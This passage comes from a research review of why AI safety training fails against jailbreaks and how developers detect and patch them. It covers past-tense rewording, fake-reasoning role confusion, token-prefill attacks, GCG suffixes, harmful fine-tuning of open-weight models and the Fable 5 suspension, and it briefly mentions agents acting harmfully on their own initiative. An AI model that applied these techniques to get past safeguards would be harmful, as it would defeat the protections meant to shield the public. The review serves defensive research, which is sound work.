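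The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before. The increase may be somewhat larger on other prompts, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat. A bigger limitation is that the researchers fixed the altered attacks in advance. Nobody studied the retrained classifier and designed an attack to beat it, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the 15-fold reduction suggests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew about the method might exploit its weaknesses.

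The method relies on the developer being able to recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it. It can't start until somebody has noticed a successful attack.

### Noticing new attacks automatically

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that step. They first tested Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, which blocked 72% of plain harmful requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same requests in three disguises. Their own classifier, AdaptiveGuard, flags prompts that differ from its training data, using the same kind of distance measure as RTV, the replacement for JBShield. It then retrains a small part of its weights on those prompts. In their tests it recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack.

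Ming and colleagues later ran AdaptiveGuard on six of Sangfor's threats, with less success. It flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples of four threats. It flagged none of the examples of the other two, both kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. Sangfor has an interest in showing that its own system is better, but the explanation is plausible, since encoded text differs from ordinary writing much more than a politely worded request does.

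Another approach avoids retraining. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) tests a system that looks up examples of safe behaviour and adds them to the model's context. Adding an example to a database should be much quicker than training a classifier, but the system has to retrieve examples that match the attack. The researchers therefore tested whether the top four results were of the right type when the database also held 50,000 other harmful prompts.

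### Detectors that label their own data

The detector that Piet and colleagues built doesn't depend on anyone reporting an attack. Each week's version labels that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the next version trains on all the prompts so far, treating those labels as correct. This cut missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Labelling every prompt by hand would have given the same result.

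This approach worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector could still recognise a slightly altered jailbreak, and training on it prepared the next version for further changes. However, the data may make the jailbreaks seem to change more slowly than they did. Piet and colleagues produced about 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreaks by sampling from just 76 exploits on the website JailbreakChat, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing support, and attaching different harmful requests to them. The detector was therefore given many of the same exploits repeatedly, which made its task easier.

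The method also needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When the detector started with one week of this data instead of a month, it could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining. Retraining every two months gave 95.5%, no better than never retraining. Training only on the prompts that the detector was least sure about, to save money, left it slightly worse than a detector that had never been updated.

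This approach can miss most attacks of an entirely new kind. Piet and colleagues had trained the detector only on jailbreaks written by people. When they tested it on two kinds of computer-generated suffix, it caught 14% of the successful GCG attacks and 10% of the successful AutoDAN ones. If a detector labels most examples of a new attack as harmless, retraining it on those labels could reinforce the mistake.

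Their second method, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a moderation tool finds a harmful answer, a language model tries to separate the exploit from the request. The system then combines the exploit with each of ten other requests, all for different kinds of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak. The variety matters because some long prompts make the model ignore the new request and answer the old one again. In that case all ten answers contain the same kind of harm, so the system correctly does not flag the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

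Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, including some that the other detector missed. Although it wasn't trained on GCG or AutoDAN attacks, it caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks.

What it misses follows from how it works:

- It misses jailbreaks tailored to one request, since they fail with the ten test requests.
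- It misses a working jailbreak if the user's request is harmless, or if the moderation tool doesn't recognise the answer as harmful.
- It often fails on nonsense text, because the language model can't tell where the exploit ends and the request begins.
- It can miss very long prompts, which leave the small model little or no room to answer.

The method also acts too late to stop the first harmful answer. Its false positive rate was 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million harmless daily requests. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the main detector's training data.

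### Counting on a patch within 24 hours

A developer can cite how quickly it blocks new jailbreaks as part of a safety case for releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a chosen limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical company. The company pays for reports of jailbreaks, searches the internet for others, and buys more on black markets. It adds what it finds to the training data for its model and classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours.

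The attacker in the example is a novice with less than $30,000 who needs at least two weeks of work to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. The attacker also has work to do besides asking questions, and experts in the example judge that more than three answers a day would bring no further benefit. A universal jailbreak that lasts one day would therefore provide three useful answers, compared with 54 for one that lasts 18 days.

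The company measures this by hiring people to attack the system. During the tests it patches each jailbreak after three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. Working jailbreaks may be too rare for a reliable measurement, so Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variants of each one and giving them to different testers. The company can then see how often a patch stops an attacker who has a slightly different version.

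If daily patching fails, the company has a month to bring the risk back down, if necessary by restricting access to the model. In the paper's simulation, the risk exceeds the limit three months after a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. A one-month deadline falls well within that time, but the simulation uses example values, and Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary.

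The 24-hour patch can work only if the company finds the jailbreak within about a day of its first use, but Discord users kept the "Anarchy" prompts off Reddit for almost five months in 2023. The patch must also stop reworded versions. And attackers must not be able to succeed by asking all their questions on the first day, as someone who needs only a set of written instructions might.

For patching to work, the harm must also happen slowly. If a few answers can cause a disaster within days, even a perfect patch could come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. Peng and colleagues similarly think rapid response suits situations where each failure does little damage.

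Daily updates are also ambitious for the main model, but more realistic for a classifier. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours would just about meet the deadline, but leave very little time for review.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had also begun keeping customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks.

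Within days, Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, which Anthropic disputed. The government acted on a different report, from Amazon researchers. Amazon called officials about it on the night of Thursday 11 June, according to a news report quoted in Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

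The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The law firm Steptoe reported that, as conditions of the return, Anthropic promised to look for weaknesses in its own systems, to work with officials on later releases, and to tell them when it found people misusing its models.

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. By her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used code with known security flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, in several steps.

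Anthropic called this routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over such a narrow jailbreak, nearly all releases of leading models would stop. The company had a large commercial interest in getting the model back, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could check its claim about them.

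The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details, so its reasoning is harder to judge. Officials may have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what the same technique could find in other software. Or they may have wanted to keep a powerful new model offline until they understood it better. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

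Moussouris told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the technique easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk from attackers. Techzine reported that she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and that more than a hundred security experts wanted the government to withdraw the order. Those experts were therefore relying largely on Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts.

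Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It reported that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time, but gave no figure for reworded versions. In the Rapid Response tests, reworded attacks succeeded noticeably more often than familiar ones. Anthropic also gave no rate for the extra false positives in coding and debugging. In a later post, it said that it doesn't intend to block harmless uses such as fixing simple or known flaws, so the new classifier probably blocks some of the work that the company wants Fable 5 to do.

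The block may also have hindered attackers very little, because when the classifier stops a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws.

It is unclear how long the repair itself took between 12 and 30 June. Anthropic spent much of that period reviewing evidence with the government and Amazon, and Sangfor's experience suggests that training a classifier can take only hours. The suspension protected the public in the meantime, but this measure works only for hosted models, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

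### What each day of delay costs

If attackers make $a$ attempts a day and a share $p$ of them succeed, then over $d$ days they can expect

$$N = a\,p\,d$$

harmful answers. Suppose they make 200 attempts a day with a jailbreak that works 40% of the time. Both numbers are invented. They get 80 harmful answers a day until the developer blocks the jailbreak.

Blocks rarely stop every attack, so the table also shows totals over 90 days, assuming attempts continue at the same rate. One column is for a patch that stops 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and another is for a patch that stops 93.6%, the average reduction for altered attacks in the Rapid Response tests.

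| Patch lag | Answers before the patch | 90-day total, 99% blocked | 90-day total, 93.6% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80 | 151 | 536 |
| 7 days | 560 | 626 | 985 |
| 18 days | 1,440 | 1,498 | 1,809 |

Cutting the lag from 18 days to 7 prevents hundreds of answers with either patch. Once the lag is down to a day, the quality of the patch matters more. With the weaker patch, about 85% of the answers then come after its release. A developer who could release a mediocre patch today or a much better one tomorrow might do well to release each when it is ready.

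Assuming a constant 200 attempts a day understates the effect of a slow patch, because a public jailbreak spreads. If attempts doubled every week from that starting rate, an 18-day lag would produce about 4,000 answers before the patch instead of 1,440. The table also counts only the answers produced after the developer learns of the attack. If attackers had already been using it for three weeks at the steady rate, every total would rise by 1,680 answers. In that case, even an instant patch would prevent less harm than earlier detection.

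How useful these answers are depends on how well the model works under a jailbreak. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of an attacker's questions right (also an invented figure). Of the 560 answers from a seven-day lag, about 300 would be correct with Haiku's loss and about 414 with Opus's.

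Individual jailbreaks vary widely around this average. Complicated ciphers reduce accuracy the most, because the model has to decode the question as well as answer it. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of this attack that were better at evading the classifier didn't make the model's answers any worse. Improving a classifier therefore doesn't necessarily force attackers to accept worse answers.

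Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on those that mainly tested knowledge, and it fell further still in a preliminary test on a longer task. An attacker who needs help with a long project may therefore get less out of a jailbreak than these figures suggest. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this in a safety case. Clymer and colleagues' simulation is consistent with that advice, since they assume that a model whose safeguards have failed is as capable as one that never had any.

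A correct answer also helps an attacker less if they could easily have got it elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests of the other models are right, everything in the Amazon report was easy to get elsewhere.

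## Why safety training fails on attacks it has not seen

Unless the developer changes a language model's weights, the model responds to a given prompt in much the same way a year after its release as on the first day, apart from random variation between answers. But people keep inventing prompts and sharing the ones that work, and safety training covered only some of the wordings they will eventually try.

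Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the model gives harmful help in response to the prompt $x$, and let $q_t(x)$ be the share of harmful requests that take that form at time $t$. The share of harmful requests that the model answers is then

$$F_t=\sum_x q_t(x)\,h(x).$$

Only $q_t$ changes over time. Suppose a new jailbreak works 60% of the time and every other harmful prompt works 0.5% of the time (both figures are invented). The model answers about 1.1% of all harmful requests when 1% of them use the jailbreak, and 12.4% when 20% do. The weights are the same in both cases, although the protection seems to have decayed. To predict how long safety training will hold, we therefore need to know which prompts it left with a high $h$, and why.

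### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make the first two aims conflict with the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more varied text than its safety training, so the model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

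Suppose a developer has trained a library chatbot not to give away the endings of detective novels. A reader asks it to complete a sentence that starts "The murderer turned out to be". Following the instruction and continuing the sentence naturally both lead to a name, and together they may outweigh the training against spoilers, a failure called competing objectives. Another reader asks for the ending in Welsh. The chatbot can read Welsh, but it answers because every example of a refusal in its training was in English, a failure called mismatched generalisation.

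Wei and colleagues built attacks on each principle and tested them on leading models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 that came from the developers' own red-teaming. Small control experiments support the explanation. One attack made the model start its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, but stopped working when the researchers replaced the phrase with "Hello!". Another included rules against using the usual language of refusals, and it got no harmful answers when the researchers reversed those rules.

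The evidence for mismatched generalisation was less direct, because outsiders couldn't see what the safety training had included. GPT-4 answered harmful requests written in an encoding that it had probably learned to read from web pages. Wei and colleagues inferred that the safety training had contained nothing similar.

They also argued that larger models wouldn't solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover all of them. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model itself.

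### A change of tense

A year later, a much simpler attack tested mismatched generalisation more cleanly. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) asked for harmful information as if it were history. Changing "How do bakers make sourdough?" to "How did bakers make sourdough?" alters one word and hardly affects what a useful answer would contain. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench up to 20 times, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the answers harmful.

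| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

A single past-tense rewording got GPT-4o to comply with 57% of the requests, and 20 attempts raised this to 88%. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance, 20 attempts would have succeeded on nearly all the requests, so the model must have resisted some much more consistently than others. The attack was weakest on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense. Under a stricter judge, the success rate after 20 attempts was 65% instead of 88%.

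The study also used that stricter judge to compare the past-tense attack with an older one, GCG. GCG suffixes worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently dealt with the known attack without making the model any more resistant to the unknown one. R2D2, whose developers had trained it specifically against GCG, did worst of all against the past-tense attack.

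Putting requests in the future tense also worked, but less well than the past tense. Unfamiliar wording therefore can't be the whole explanation unless the training data happened to contain more requests about the future, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider possible. They also suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. If so, the models were applying a reasonable rule too broadly, since many questions about past crimes are legitimate.

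The weakness was easy to fix once someone had found it. The researchers retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other half. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack still worked 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests.

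Even so, the past-tense attack still worked on leading models a year later. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some of the external safeguards relaxed, so the results are fairly direct evidence about safety training. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 largely resisted older attacks such as DAN but were most vulnerable to the past-tense attack. It often worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and worked less well on the reasoning model o3. These findings are qualitative because the automatic grader made many mistakes, especially with Claude's answers.

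Most of o3's remaining failures involved encoded text, rare languages or several techniques at once. The failures against combined techniques fit a hypothesis in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) that techniques a model resists separately may work together because the combination is further from anything in its training.

Past-tense requests also jailbreak image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) started with a past-tense request and then adapted the follow-up prompts to the model's responses. This raised the average success rate across three systems from 34% to 62%. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, between 67% and 100%, so the exact rate is uncertain. By either set of figures, the systems defended poorly against an attack that had been public for almost two years.

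### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Wei and colleagues' attack with an enthusiastic opening suggested that the start of an answer matters a great deal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much. They compared two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the versions that existed before safety training. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, they calculated at each position $k$

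$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})},$$

where the sum covers every possible next token $v$, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before safety training and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ the model after it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. For example, suppose the trained model begins with a refusal 99% of the time and the base model 10% of the time. Counting only those two outcomes, the divergence is about 2.2. If the chances at a later position are 55% and 50%, it is 0.005.

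The researchers ran 330 harmful requests through the base and safety-trained versions of each model, supplying a harmful answer one token at a time. The two versions' next-token predictions differed widely for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

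Starting an answer with a refusal can make even a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%, because text that starts this way rarely goes on to fulfil the request.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the product of two parts,

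$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

the chance of its first token and the chance of the rest given that token. Suppose safety training cuts the first part to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model then almost never gives the harmful answer by itself, but an attacker who can control the first token gets it 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2's trained version. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57%. GCG exploits the same weakness, since its search favours suffixes that make the model begin by agreeing.

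Ordinary safety training doesn't teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer, because the training rarely includes that situation. People who write example answers don't start explaining something harmful and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and once it has learned to refuse at the start, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

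Qi and colleagues therefore constructed such examples. They trained Llama-2 to refuse 256 harmful requests, with the refusal coming immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
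| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model became slightly less useful, as its win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was largest for the attack that most resembled the new training examples. GCG still worked on nearly one request in five, and the experiment did not include attacks designed with the new training in mind.

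Later work has pushed the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with its method and 3.3 with a standard one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can still indicate that an answer is harmful long after the answer has started. The signal is weak in the answer's own tokens but becomes clear if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A defence could therefore use this signal to interrupt a harmful answer that the model would otherwise keep writing.

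### Recognising instructions by their style

Another weakness is in how a model identifies who wrote a piece of text. A chatbot receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence. Markers separate these roles, and developers train the model to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely much more on the style of the text than on the markers to identify its role.

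One attack adds fake reasoning, in the style of the model's own, to a user's message. Without it, six OpenAI models answered at most 4% of 313 harmful requests. With it, o4-mini and the two open-weight gpt-oss models answered more than 80%, and three versions of GPT-5 answered between 17% and 52%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Fake reasoning that justified an answer with an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for more plausible reasoning.

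Next, the researchers had another model rewrite the fake reasoning in a different style while keeping the same argument. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A loss of persuasiveness probably doesn't explain the drop, since absurd arguments had worked almost as well as plausible ones.

Ye and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify the role of a piece of text from the model's hidden states. They trained it on ordinary web text, with identical passages placed inside each kind of role marker, so it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the classifier gave an 85% probability that the model's reasoning was reasoning. The probability was 83% with no markers and 85% with all the text marked as the user's.

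A model may not internally distinguish its own reasoning from text that merely reads like it. In 1,000 attempts to make AI agents leak data, the degree of confusion predicted how often attacks succeeded, from 2% of the time where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

A model that refuses an instruction because it has identified the source should also refuse new wordings, but one that refuses because the text resembles a known attack may miss an attack in a new style. Ye and colleagues think current defences depend mostly on this resemblance, which would explain why models can score nearly perfectly on standard tests and then fail against human attackers. Their results strongly support this for attacks that imitate a trusted role. Role confusion doesn't explain the many jailbreaks that don't imitate anyone, such as rewording a request in the past tense.

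### Why one jailbreak works on several models

Models from different developers often have the same gaps in their safety training, which makes each gap matter more. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied why in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made from 33 techniques and 313 harmful requests, on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

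They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For 10,000 harmless instructions, they found the 100 others that each model's hidden states placed closest to it. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two models' sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|},$$

which is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, but no very similar pair had weak transfer.

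A correlation like this could mean only that similar models had similar safety training. The researchers therefore deliberately made some models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. Jailbreaks developed on the imitating model worked better on the model it had copied. This is stronger evidence that shared representations help jailbreaks transfer, though imitation may also copy behaviours that the similarity score doesn't measure.

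Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks reflect a deeper flaw than safety training failing to generalise. The two explanations are compatible. Gaps in the training data leave some prompts unprotected, and the way a model represents text affects which ones. Models with similar representations would then tend to be vulnerable to similar prompts, even if different companies trained them.

One discovery can therefore open exposure windows on several companies' products at once, as Kuszmar's Inception did. Monitoring also becomes less effective, because an attacker can do most of the work on a downloaded model, where no company sees the failed attempts, and try only the finished prompt on a commercial chatbot.

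### Retraining an open-weight model

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them instead of searching for a prompt. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, adjusting all the weights slightly at each step. The model gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time before retraining, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens, where the original safety training had also had the most effect.

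Training can also weaken refusals by accident. Training the same model on harmless datasets raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4% for conversation summaries, 15.4% for database queries and 3.3% for school mathematics problems. Gemma barely changed on any of the three, so the damage depends on the model as well as the data.

One remedy is to penalise changes to the first five tokens during retraining. With this penalty, the 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate to 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and the conversation summaries raised it to 3.2% instead of 23.4%. The model still learned to summarise almost as well. A company that lets customers retrain its model on its own computers could apply such a penalty to every job, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

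Protection for open-weight models must therefore already be in the weights and survive whatever training the attacker chooses. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024) presented a method that prepares a model by exposing it to simulated retraining attacks. The paper describes the method as the first to withstand rigorous red-teaming, which its developers carried out themselves.

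Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). They found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random order of the training examples, could defeat a defence that had passed its original tests. Their main conclusion was that a few failed attacks are little evidence that a defence will withstand others, because an attacker can vary the data, the training settings and the number of steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reported that the problem persisted.

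*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead removed text about biological threats from the data before training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models had little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than earlier methods that work on a finished model. Their other abilities did not suffer noticeably.

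The contrast with six steps is striking, but the two experiments measured different things. Llama-2 already had the knowledge and only needed to stop refusing, whereas the filtered models had to learn the subject. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, and a developer has to decide what to remove before an expensive training run. Filtering suits subjects with a distinct specialist literature. Removing what a model needs to write a fraudulent email would be much harder, because ordinary emails teach nearly the same skill.

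*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that once a model is public, there are many ways to compromise it and few to defend it. It also found little public evidence that developers thoroughly test what their open-weight models can do after someone removes the safeguards.

### What a theorem can and can't rule out

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, training can't make a model safe against every prompt. The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of the behaviour, though people often summarise it as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that has one.

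It treats the model's output $P$ as a mixture of two sources of text,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. A score from $-1$ to $1$ says how good the behaviour is. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weight $\alpha$ is above zero, however small.
- The bad source stays bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$.
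- The two sources write differently enough that each sentence from the bad one provides, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence $\beta$ about which source it came from.

Then for any small $\epsilon$ there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

The idea is similar to updating a belief. At the start, the odds in favour of the bad source are tiny. Every sentence in its style multiplies them by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so after $n$ sentences they are about

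$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}.$$

This growth soon overcomes a small starting value. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\log(1/\alpha)=20$, $\beta=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If better training made the bad source a million times rarer, four sentences would be enough. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one would add only 0.7 to the original 2.4.

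The weakest assumption is that a model is a mixture of two separable sources, one good and one bad. Real models don't come divided this way, and Wolf and colleagues had to use a specially retrained copy of Llama 2 as the bad source. The second assumption is also demanding. A model might have a small chance of writing a harmful sentence but usually correct itself afterwards, and the theorem doesn't apply to such a model. The theorem also covers only the model, not any classifiers around it.

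Even where the assumptions hold, the formula gives the length of a prompt, not the effort of finding it. Wolf and colleagues argue that the effort is small because an attacker can use sentences written by a badly behaved model as the prompt. When they prompted the original Llama 2 with sentences from the retrained copy, it lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to the prediction.

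But the experiments tested attitudes, such as being disagreeable or opposing immigration, for which suitable sentences are easy to get. To use this attack against a leading model's biology safeguards, someone would first need another model that willingly writes expert text about biological weapons, and would then have much less need of the leading one. The theorem is a good reason to doubt claims of perfect safety training, but it does not establish how long a jailbreak takes to find, which could be ten minutes or several months of work by a specialist team.

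Wolf and colleagues also noticed that $\beta$ was about five times higher in Llama 2 after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before. They conjecture that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

### Training that might generalise

Several newer methods are meant to teach a model something broader than a list of prompts to refuse. One trains it to reason about the developer's policies before answering. The first models trained this way did little better against past-tense attacks, which had a 78% success rate on o1-preview. When attacks succeeded, the summary of o1's reasoning often included a note that the request might be harmful, but o1 then treated it as a historical question. The answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models, so the success rate alone may understate the improvement.

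By 2025, o3, a reasoning model, was much more resistant than GPT-4o to harmful requests reworded in the past tense. But reasoning doesn't always help. OpenAI also tested whether models acting as mathematics tutors could be talked into giving away the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Claude Opus 4 with it.

Automated attackers can widen the range of prompts that training covers. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mostly through prompt injection. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it caused a genuine failure, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack while still completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. In one set of scenarios it had not trained on, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

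OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. An early version of GPT-Red had independently found the fake-reasoning attack, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability or increase in unnecessary refusals.

These large improvements show that role confusion is at least partly treatable. It is unclear whether the model now identifies the source of text more reliably or has seen so many fake-reasoning attacks that it recognises most of them. Repeating Ye and colleagues' classifier experiment on GPT-5.6 could help to settle this, but only OpenAI has the necessary access. The 0.05% figure also comes from tests with the same attacker that supplied the training data. The UK's AI Security Institute, using its own attacks,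 still found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

Anthropic tested training on principles in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), which studied cases where a model acting as an agent does something harmful on its own initiative. Training on situations close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so the score made the model look safer than it was. Training on material quite unlike the test worked better. This material included documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave), stories about AIs behaving well, and conversations in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. Examples of good behaviour were often not enough by themselves, and it helped to have the model explain why one action was better than another.

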